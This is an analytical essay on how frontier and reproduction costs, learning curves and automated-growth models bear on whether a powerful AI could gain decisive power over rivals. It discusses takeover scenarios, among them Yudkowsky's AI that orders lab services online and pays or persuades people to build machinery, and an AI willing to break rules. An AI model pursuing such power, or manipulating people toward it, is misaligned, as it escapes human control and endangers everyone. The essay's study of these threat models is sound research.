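# The Rising Cost of Frontier Experiments, the Falling Cost of Repeating Old Ones, and What This Means for a Powerful AI

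## The rising cost of the newest experiment and the falling cost of repeating old ones

In many fields of science and industry, the newest experiment costs more each decade, while the cost of repeating an old one falls, sometimes to a tiny fraction of what the pioneers paid. Engineers have measured this fall since 1936, when Theodore Wright published a study of airplane production costs. The pattern has since entered debates about artificial intelligence. Researchers who expect AI systems far more capable than people disagree about how much physical equipment such a system would need to overpower everyone else, and part of the disagreement is about cost. The system would face very different costs depending on whether it needed machines nobody has built yet or could use ones already on the market.

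The *frontier cost* of a field is the cost of doing its most demanding work to date for the first time. *Reproduction cost* is what it costs today to repeat work that was once at the frontier. For example, Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the Human Genome Project had an approved cost of $3 billion, and that sequencing a human genome cost publicly funded American centres about $95.3 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022.

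The cost of the newest experiment can rise while the cost of repeating an old one falls, because the newest experiment can grow in size while the old one stays the same. Suppose a field measures its achievements in some unit, such as letters of DNA read or the energy of a particle beam, and the cost of an achievement is its size times the price per unit. If the price per unit halves over a decade and the leading laboratory aims four times as high, the frontier cost doubles, while the old achievement costs half of what it did. If the laboratory had aimed only one and a half times as high, both costs would have fallen. Explaining a rising frontier cost therefore requires explaining why laboratories tend to raise their targets faster than the price per unit falls.

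### Why the frontier cost rises

Researchers with limited budgets usually do the cheap, informative experiments first, so the experiments left undone tend to need more equipment, people or patience. This selection argument is hard to test because nobody lists the costs of experiments that haven't been tried. It also has exceptions. A new instrument can make many cheap experiments possible again, and in a young field even the most demanding experiment so far may cost very little.

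When a component gets cheaper, a laboratory can keep the savings or spend them on a bigger goal, and laboratories competing to be first have a strong incentive to spend them. The same gain in efficiency can therefore let newcomers reach an existing level of performance for less, called the *access effect*, and let those who already spend heavily reach a new level, called the *performance effect*. Leading chip factories and the largest AI training runs have become more expensive even as each transistor and each calculation got cheaper.

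Some indirect evidence for this comes from Indian manufacturing. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) cites a study by Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew in which unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise as production accumulated, probably because research and development in those industries went into better products, which cost more to make. The study covered ordinary factory goods and did not adjust costs for quality, so its finding is consistent with the claim about frontier experiments but does not establish it.

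Pioneers also pay for not knowing what the work will involve. In 1985, nobody had sequenced a human genome, so there was no known price to go by. Wetterstrand and LoTempio recount that the expected cost at the time was about $100 million. The approved figure was about $3 billion.

### Why repetition gets cheaper

Repeating an achievement costs less than doing it first, partly because the pioneer has already paid for the discovery, including the dead ends. Someone repeating it knows that the design works and does not need to build three prototypes in the hope that one succeeds.

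In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, tried to measure how much copying saves, in what Mansfield calls the first empirical study of the subject. They took 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast, and compared what each cost the innovator with what a legal copy cost an imitator. They counted all costs up to the product's launch: applied research, specification, a pilot plant or prototype, plant and equipment, the start-up of manufacturing and marketing, and inventing around any patent. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the copy cost on average about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long.

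The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. For roughly one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, and not because the copy was better. In a substantial share of these cases the innovator had a technological edge, often from know-how that came from long experience with related products and that no patent disclosed. Such know-how, which practitioners hold and have not fully written down, is called *tacit knowledge*, and it is the main reason a published result can remain expensive to repeat. The study is limited because 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet, and the figures for those are the innovators' own estimates.

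Patents were only a modest obstacle to copying in most industries. Imitators had copied 60% of the patented successful innovations within four years of launch, and firms estimated that a patent raised a copier's costs by a median of 11%. For drugs the figure was about 30%, because a rival can often work out a new drug's composition quickly and, without a patent in the way, start making it. So when a patent lapses, the cost of reproduction falls a lot in some industries but only a little in most. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, since the innovator would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

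Easy copying also draws in competitors. Mansfield found that rivals were more likely to enter within four years where imitation was cheap relative to innovation, and that industries whose products are easy to copy tend to be less concentrated. As suppliers multiply, their margins shrink, which lowers the price buyers pay. Used equipment also lowers prices, because leading laboratories and factories sell their old machines when they move on to newer ones, often for much less than a new machine would cost. However, the supply of second-hand machines can never exceed the number originally bought new.

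A saving of a third is still far smaller than the fall in the cost of sequencing a genome, which dropped by a factor of about 170,000 in two decades. Mansfield's imitators were copying products that had only recently reached the market, and paying to set up their own factories. Falls of several orders of magnitude must have other causes, and the one measured for longest is growth in volume.

### Wright's law

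Wright conjectured that the cost of building a given model of airplane in a given plant falls by a constant proportion each time the total number built doubles. The regularity goes by several names, among them *learning curve*, experience curve and *Wright's law*. In symbols,

c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

where c(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, c₁ is the cost of the first, and b is a positive number that differs between products. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b) whatever x happens to be. The proportion by which cost falls at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the *learning rate*.

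Wright found a learning rate of 20% for airplanes, which makes 2^(−b) equal to 0.8 and b about 0.32. The cost of a unit falls to 80% of the first unit's after one doubling of cumulative production, 64% after two, and about 11% after ten. The first ten doublings take a producer to the 1,024th unit. The next ten lower the cost to a little over 1% of the first unit's, but they take the producer past a million units. Costs therefore tend to fall steeply early in a product's life and slowly later on, unless production keeps growing at a steady percentage rate. At a 20% learning rate, the 170,000-fold fall in the cost of sequencing a genome would need about 54 doublings. Counted from the first genome, that is some 18 quadrillion genomes, or more than two million for every person alive. Volume at Wright's rate cannot account for the fall, and much of it came from new sequencing methods.

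*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law against five other formulas, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. The test was *hindcasting*, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and checking its forecast against what came next. Wright's law forecast best, though by a small margin. On the fitted values, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The costs of beer and offshore gas pipelines fell along curves of the same general shape as those of computers and chips, but more slowly.

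Costs fall at very different speeds. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives ranges for the number of doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. The ranges come from the supplement to the study by Nagy and colleagues. The last two columns below are calculated from those ranges.

| Industry group | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | Cost left after ten doublings |
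|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% | 0.1% to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% | 0.1% to 6% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% | 3% to 50% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 29% to 13% | 3% to 25% |

A thousandfold increase in production can thus cut a cost to a thousandth or only to a half, depending on the product, so Wright's 20% is not a reliable guide to a new case without that case's own history. The database is also skewed, because Nagy and colleagues took every series they could find that had at least ten unbroken years of production data and kept the same functional unit throughout. This excludes anything built only once or a handful of times, including many scientific instruments.

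### Whether volume or time drives the fall

Wright's law ties cost to the number of units made. A rival formula, a generalised form of Moore's law, ties it only to time, with each technology getting cheaper by a fixed percentage every year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that this formula works well for many technologies, though the rate differs between them. A wealthy buyer can lower the price by ordering in bulk if volume drives cost, but has to wait if time does.

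Ordinary data can hardly distinguish costs that fall with cumulative production from costs that fall with time. Sahal noticed the reason in 1979. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m per year and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g per year, eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law, with b equal to m/g. For example, if an industry's cumulative output doubles every three years while its costs drop about 7% a year, a plot of cost against output shows a learning rate of 20%, a plot of cost against date shows a steady annual decline, and both fit. Nagy and colleagues checked this on their 62 technologies. In almost every case, production had grown roughly exponentially and the measured b was close to m/g.

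Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached the same result with a different statistical model and 51 products. They showed that forecasts from Wright's law would clearly beat forecasts based on time alone only if production swung up and down a lot, which it rarely does. They also list reasons to doubt that higher volume causes costs to fall. Cheaper goods sell better, so falling costs may be driving up volume instead. Some technologies improved a great deal before anyone produced them commercially, and research spending, input prices and factory size all change over the same years.

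War production helps with this problem, because armies order what the battlefield requires and their orders can fall as quickly as they rise. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer study American output in the Second World War, including an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly production peaked at 400 that September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling, closely tracking the total number built. This is hard to explain if only the current scale of production matters.

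Their wider data come in three sets. The largest, by number of monthly observations, covers labour per unit in 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles. When the analysis allowed only for cumulative production, labour per unit fell 20% with each doubling of production, the same figure Wright found. When it included a time trend and used month-to-month changes, the fall due to production shrank to about 14% per doubling, and the trend accounted for a third of the total decline. In the second set, on the unit costs of more than 500 military products, the fall due to production was under 4% per doubling and the trend accounted for 60% of the decline. In the third, on contract prices, the figures were about 7% and 54%.

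*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version of the paper, keeps the conclusion that volume and time mattered about equally. This is the strongest causal evidence in this group of studies, because demand depended little on price. The result for contract prices is shaky, however, because the effect of production disappeared once each series had its own time trend, and the error margins were too wide to settle the matter. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in bulk, whereas in much of modern technology one design replaces another.

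"Time" in these regressions stands in for whatever improved regardless of how many units of the product the factories had made, such as knowledge from other industries. So a buyer who orders in bulk can speed up only part of the fall in cost by itself. The rest depends on what everyone else learns in the meantime.

### What abundant intelligence would change

Suppose an AI system, or whoever controls one, could use as much skilled thinking as it wanted. Physical things would still be scarce for some time. Economists call an input a *bottleneck* if it limits output no matter how much of the other inputs is added, and Forethought expects the infrastructure for running experiments to be a bottleneck for some kinds of technological progress. The question is whether the cost of the newest experiments would hold such a system back, or only the cost of repeating old ones.

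The difference could be large. Much of what Mansfield's imitators lacked was know-how. An AI that had mastered a field might supply some of it cheaply, although the part that depends on practitioners' manual skills and habits could be harder to supply. The plant and equipment would still cost money. In a note it calls rough, Forethought tentatively estimates that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to run it, the world's stock of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. At the frontier, thinking is only one of several inputs, and someone still has to build the new machine, run it and find out what it does.

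The debate is really about *decisive power*, an advantage large enough that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. This is a high standard, and meeting it depends on how strong others are. A country with the world's largest army lacks decisive power if its neighbours together could hold it off, and a company that earns more than all its competitors lacks it if a government can still shut the company down. An AI might therefore make itself enormously productive and still fall well short of decisive power.

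There are three main views on what these costs mean for a powerful AI. Some hold that *established capacity*, meaning the machines, factories and services that already exist or that anyone can order, is enough for a sufficiently capable AI to gain decisive power, so it would face only reproduction costs. Others hold that gaining that much power would require machines that haven't been invented yet, so the AI would need the time and money that frontier experiments take. A third view is that price matters little, because anything cheap for the AI is also cheap for its rivals, who would buy it too.

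## The case that a capable AI could work with established capacity

People who think established capacity would be enough for a powerful AI give two reasons. The first is that the AI could invent something new and make it with equipment and services already on sale. The best-known version of this argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. The second is that the AI might not need to invent anything, because ordinary factories with robots in place of workers could build more factories and more robots until their owner out-produced everyone else. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast that could happen.

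### Inventing with tools already on sale

Yudkowsky claims that a mind far more capable than ours would need only a modest way to affect the world, such as an internet connection, to gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human industry. In his example, the AI orders from commercial laboratory services online, pays or persuades someone to do the remaining work by hand, and then builds advanced machinery of its own.

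The AI in Yudkowsky's example does frontier work but pays roughly what any other customer would pay for the equipment. It would save money by foreseeing the dead ends that a pioneer normally pays for. Yudkowsky calls the example a lower bound, the least he thinks such a mind could manage, so an objection to this route doesn't refute the general claim. This also makes the general claim hard to test.

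The argument assumes that the AI could predict how an untested design would behave, accurately enough to succeed within a few tries. Yudkowsky offers two reasons to believe this. The first is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed everything people knew about the game in about a day. The second is that human researchers usually need far more evidence than is theoretically necessary, so a better mind would have a lot of room to improve on them. A yes-or-no result that nobody could have predicted can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the competing hypotheses. If a million designs are equally likely to be the one that works, twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no tests could find it, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

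But the same arithmetic also sets a minimum. No AI could be sure of finding the right design in ten tests unless it already had reasons to favour some designs over others. Even twenty tests are enough only if each one halves the remaining candidates. Building one design and seeing whether it works is much less informative, since a failure rules out only one candidate in a million. So the AI would need either very informative experiments or existing data that had already narrowed the field to a few designs. We don't know whether the world's published measurements contain that much information about, say, a new kind of machine. If they don't, the AI would have to collect the missing information, however intelligent it was.

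AlphaZero supports this case less than it seems to, because it learned from an enormous number of games. It could play so many because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can simulate them exactly. Where physicists can simulate a system accurately and with little computation, an AI could run its trials in the same way. Where they can't, it would have to rely on skill it had learned elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) would cost too much, so any system capable of building it must generalise far beyond its training. His argument describes what such a system would need to be like, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

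Yudkowsky's best precedent is protein folding. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes that proteins fold into, and he remarks that this objection has become rarer since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The program replaced a great deal of laboratory work with prediction, but it learned from a large archive of shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. Critics of his scenario expect that no such archive would exist for truly new capabilities, and that someone would have to build the instruments to create one.

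### Growing by copying what already exists

Binder avoids the question of prediction by assuming no new technology after the AI itself. He starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI smart enough to do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. People have steered mechanical arms from a distance since the late 1940s, for example to handle radioactive material, so the hardware can already do skilled work if something competent controls it.

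He then calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The AI also needs servers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts in which Binder sets out the technical details, estimates that each would cost about $425,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling. His central estimate is that one server could do the thinking of roughly 130 workers. That number depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain, for which plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

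The data come from *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe 2017 and cover 402 industries. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment, and how quickly they wear out. Binder uses 398 of the industries and adds two of his own, robots and computing. Nobody mass-produces such robots yet, so he assumes that making them takes a mix of the inputs that existing industries buy: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. In his model, each industry buys robots and computing in proportion to the labour it uses now.

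The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. If people consume nothing, output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to expand every industry at the rate g. The highest g that satisfies the equation is the *von Neumann growth rate*, and only one mix of industries achieves it. *Even if workers could live on air* (Vienneau, 2014) explains that this rate is also the highest possible rate of profit in an economy that pays no wages.

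For example, suppose an economy has 100 machines and 100 robots, and each machine needs one robot to run it. A machine in a mine produces 20 tonnes of material a year. A machine in a machine works builds two new machines a year, each from 8 tonnes of material. A machine in a robot factory builds 20 robots a year, each from 1 tonne. If 45 machines are in the mines, 50 in the machine works and 5 in the robot factory, then over a year they produce 900 tonnes of material and turn all of it into 100 machines and 100 robots. Ignoring wear, the economy has doubled, and it will double again the next year if it keeps the same split. If people had to run the machines, the 100 new ones would stand idle, which is why rich countries today don't grow this way.

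The example also shows how much growth depends on the machine time and material needed to make robots. Of the 100 machines, 90 supply new machines and 10 supply robots, with five building the robots and five mining their material. If a robot took ten times as much machine time and material to make, doubling both machines and robots within a year would take 190 machines. With only 100, the economy could grow by about 53% a year and would double in a little over a year and a half. If robots were no harder to make than in the original example, but people consumed half of everything the economy could make, growth would be 50% a year.

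Binder's main estimate is that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods would double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. The table below shows how the estimate changes with each complication added in the series. I calculated the doubling times from the growth rates in the series.

| Added to the calculation | Years to double, plants running as they do today | Years to double, plants running around the clock |
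|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline figure of one year leaves out the last row, which matters a lot. That row rests on a standard economic model of how much people save, which may not apply if countries or companies are racing each other. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment well above today's level, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months.

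He also writes in the article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. The series implies a larger effect. With plants running around the clock, the tenfold rise cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. At today's operating hours, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Growth would still be extraordinary by historical standards, but over 40% slower. In a reply to readers, Binder grants that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects that such costs would soon fall.

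Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a single industry that would grow at a rate a if new equipment started work immediately. If it takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g solves

g = a · e^(−gτ)

When *a* is 0.8 a year, a delay of six months lowers growth to about 0.59, and a delay of two years lowers it to about 0.38. Doubling *a* to 1.6 while keeping the two-year delay raises growth only to about 0.54. Slow construction therefore wastes much of the benefit of better production. In the table above, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. The average delay is also about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually.

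Raw materials are a relatively small problem because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is an exception, since Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times the size would use up most of the reserves. An economy that ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79. He accepts a reader's objection that four hours of storage is too little.

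In the third part of the series, Binder considers an automated economy that may also use old production methods. He finds that American methods from 1947 reproduce themselves more than twice as fast as those of 2017. Since the war, manufacturers have mostly saved labour by buying more machinery, which makes sense when workers are expensive. If robots do the work at around 8% of a human wage, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery becomes a better deal than one with five workers and a lot of it. Binder's model can choose among five vintages of method for 97 of the 398 industries. Together with other changes, such as getting rid of offices, this lowers his central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is less confident in these figures, partly because many goods have changed too much since 1947 to compare.

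### Does growth need new ideas?

Binder argues that his growth calculation holds even if ideas are getting harder to find, as some evidence suggests, because it assumes no research at all. Economists usually expect growth in the richest countries to depend on new ideas, because the usual theory takes the workforce as given and extra machines soon have nobody to run them. An economy that can build its own workers can grow by building more of them.

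This is a good reply to the objection as it stands, but it covers less than it seems to. Binder says in his replies to readers that the calculation assumes the research needed to create the AI and make the robots work is already finished. The calculation also shows only that the economy could make more of what it already makes. If decisive power required a weapon or machine that doesn't exist yet, doubling the output of steel and drones would help only by funding the research.

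The economists Jones and Tonetti find much slower growth. In their model AI takes over tasks gradually, and the tasks still done by people limit total output, so that by 2040 it is only 4% higher than it would otherwise be. They call the paper very preliminary, and their estimate of how fast automation spreads comes from ChatGPT. Binder replies to this kind of argument that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. His reply works if people can switch jobs easily and the remaining tasks don't need rare skills. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the economy AI will automate and how soon, which can't be determined from input-output tables.

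*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines growth as explosive when yearly world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Doubling every year is more than three times that rate. The review warns against high confidence in such forecasts, partly because they apply economic models to conditions in which no one has seen them work. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years of an economy with ordinary human workers, so it isn't much evidence about an economy automated by AI. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is, which seems right.

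### Why the first doubling is the slowest

A yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up 17.1% of the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from 4.7% to 19.5%. In the three-industry example, if only 10 of the 100 machines could build machines, the first year would produce just 20 new ones, regardless of how many mines and robots were available.

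The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover with 71 broader industries, while holding people's consumption at its current level. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of progress, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow and expensive to build. If people save half their income and the construction delay is half a year, utility output doubles after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

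The United States has roughly $50 trillion in fixed assets, but allowing any of them to be torn down and reused for parts in Binder's model saved a few months at most. Much of the existing stock is housing, shops and offices, which are little use for building factories, and most of the rest already makes things that people need. The capacity that matters is therefore a fairly small part of the economy: the firms that make machinery, metals and buildings. An AI would have to compete with other buyers for their output, and prices would rise.

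Starting small need not delay growth by much. In a simpler model, Binder imagines investors putting a fixed share of national output each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if the share is 13%, roughly the most the economy could spare, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because the automated sector can make up the difference with a few more doublings of its own. The model assumes, however, that the sector can always buy what it needs and that nobody interferes with it for twelve years.

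### Two quicker estimates from Forethought

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached the Forethought note's one-year doubling time for robots by two methods, before Binder published his series. The first compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value it adds in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it in the form of new factories, the stock of factories doubles in a year. For American manufacturing as a whole, the note gives $2.6 billion of output in 2022 from $5.4 billion of physical capital, which means a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four.

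Those dollar figures can't be right as printed. The Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary* reports that American manufacturers spent $314.3 billion on new buildings and equipment in 2022, 58 times the printed value of everything they owned. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2023) put all the country's fixed assets at about $88.9 trillion at the end of 2022. The correct unit is almost certainly trillions. The mistake doesn't change the estimate, which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

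The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The authors assume that a robot would work three times the hours at twice the average productivity, which would make its work worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months. The authors lengthen this to between one and two years because the factories that make the robots must also be built, and building them quickly costs more. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making a robot. They trust this method less than the first.

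The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it appears because the estimates aren't independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. The note is also inconsistent, since its main text suggests a doubling time on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Davidson and Hadshar also think AI could get far more out of existing factories before robots replaced anyone. They think constant AI advice to workers wearing sensors might double output per worker. Better-run firms might triple output, and a larger manual workforce might double it again, for a total of about ten times. Binder is much more cautious. He cites data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he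 thinks only about a third of the spread between plants reflects anything AI could fix.

The two analyses differ most over what happens after the first doublings. Binder's main calculation keeps technology fixed, so growth stays at a steady rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to follow Wright's law, and cheaper robots multiply faster. In their table of the doublings needed to halve a cost, the figure for robots is 1, but it comes from an investment firm that published no underlying data. The table also gives 3 for the economy as a whole, 2 to 10 for farming, and 0.2 for computer chips, an outlier. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

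If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the last three take nine months. The nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take a little over five years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the same increase would take seven years. The calculation assumes that every part of the economy gets cheaper at this pace. Forethought acknowledges that a single type of equipment with a worse learning curve could hold back the rest.

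### What a head start is worth

Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In general, a lead of T years means 2^(T/d) times the production, where d is the doubling time in years. With his doubling time of 1.2 years, which includes delays, a two-year lead means about 3.2 times the production. If people consume part of the output and doubling takes 2.2 years, the same lead means about 1.9 times. These ratios apply only once the leader has reached full speed. During the first four years, when electricity output doubles only once, a two-year lead would give a considerably smaller advantage.

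Production matters for power because armies need equipment. An automated economy could out-produce its rivals in every kind of weapon, with no workers to make them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with such an economy could field more firepower than a much larger one without it. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

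For decisive power, however, the starting size matters a lot. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it quadrupled its output while everyone else stood still, it would have 57%, a small majority that probably wouldn't be decisive on its own. An AI that controlled a thousandth of the world's output would need ten doublings just to match everyone else. At one doubling a year, it would need a decade in which nobody copied or stopped it.

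Once rivals start growing at the same steady rate, the leader's advantage stops widening. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explains how it might keep widening if growth accelerated as an economy got bigger. He uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the pace. Take two economies with sizes of 2 and 1, and set k to 0.1. The larger one starts out growing at 20% a year and the smaller at 10%. After four years the larger has grown to 10 and the smaller to about 1.7, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. After four and a half years it is elevenfold. The formula makes the larger economy infinite after five years, so it can only describe growth until some physical limit gets in the way.

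Trade weakens the argument, since smaller countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of the world's output before it could outgrow the rest. He finds this plausible for the United States, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would take the American share to about 70%. He is much less sure that the leader could stop others from copying its technology, and thinks doing so would take a large, well-coordinated effort. One commenter on the essay thought even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

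That condition is harder to meet for an AI that grows by copying factories than for the one Yudkowsky imagines. Mines, power plants and factories are large and easy to see, and building enough of them would take years, during which governments could bomb, blockade or seize them. Yudkowsky's AI could do its early work through ordinary commercial orders, and he doesn't expect people to have time to react. But his version requires an AI that can predict how untested designs will behave, while Binder's requires only machines that people already know how to build and an AI that can run them.

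## The case that new powers need new machines

Many people who expect AI to become extremely capable still doubt that it could predict the behaviour of untested designs as accurately as Yudkowsky's scenario requires. They think some facts can only be learned from experiments nobody has run, and that some of those experiments need machines nobody has built. If decisive power depended on experiments that need new machines, an AI limited to equipment already on the market couldn't gain it, however cheap that equipment had become.

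### What more intelligence cannot replace

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists what might hold back a very intelligent AI. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that work ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

He names five limits. The outside world has its own speed, because cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three weeks. Laws, habits and institutions also slow things down, although an AI willing to break rules would be less constrained by them. Finally, physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum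 energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Missing data matters most to whether new machines are needed. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. An observation changes the odds between two theories only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If both predict the same readings at every energy that existing accelerators can reach, more runs won't change the odds, though someone might still prefer the simpler theory. Building more accelerators of the same kind wouldn't help either, because none would reach the energies where the theories disagree.

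However, the example is more about knowledge than power. If two theories make the same predictions at familiar energies, an engineer building a device that works at those energies can ignore the difference between them. A new accelerator would lead to new powers only if its discoveries made a new kind of device possible.

Amodei doesn't think most of these limits are permanent. A clever enough system could help build the bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. He expects other inputs to severely limit what AI can do at first, and AI to find ways around these limits over time, except for the laws of physics. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments and hardware design take time and need a certain number of rounds.

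### A ceiling set by experiments

Economists have a standard way to describe inputs that can only partly replace each other. Let L be the amount of thinking, K the amount of experimental work and Y the rate of progress. If both inputs count equally,

Y = (½ · L^θ + ½ · K^θ)^(1/θ)

This is a *constant-elasticity production function*. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − θ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the relative price of the two inputs changed by 1%, a laboratory that minimizes its costs would change the ratio in which it uses them by σ%.

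With an elasticity of 0.5, θ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

If L and K are both 1, Y is also 1. Ten times as much thinking raises Y to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited thinking can't raise it above 2, because the term 1/K remains, and only more experiments can raise that limit.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the elasticity. In every row, K stays at 1 and Y starts at 1.

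| Elasticity | Progress with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

Above an elasticity of 1, thinking can replace experiments altogether. In the last row, a laboratory that ran no experiments and did a hundred times the thinking would still progress 25 times as fast as it did originally. Below 1, a laboratory that runs no experiments makes no progress. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If experiments counted for a tenth of the total instead of half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2.

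Y is the rate of progress, so a field can keep advancing even if Y has a ceiling. An AI that could only double Y would still make twenty years of progress in ten. The formula also treats all experiments as interchangeable, which suits work that more of the same equipment can speed up. But it overestimates progress when the missing experiment needs a kind of machine that doesn't exist, because K is then zero for that question, no matter how many old machines are bought.

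### What the formula implies for real research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management (not the Jones who wrote with Tonetti), applies the same mathematics to research as a whole in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes, telescopes and accelerators as well as AI. In his model, AI's effect depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how well it does them and how badly the remaining tasks hold everything else back.

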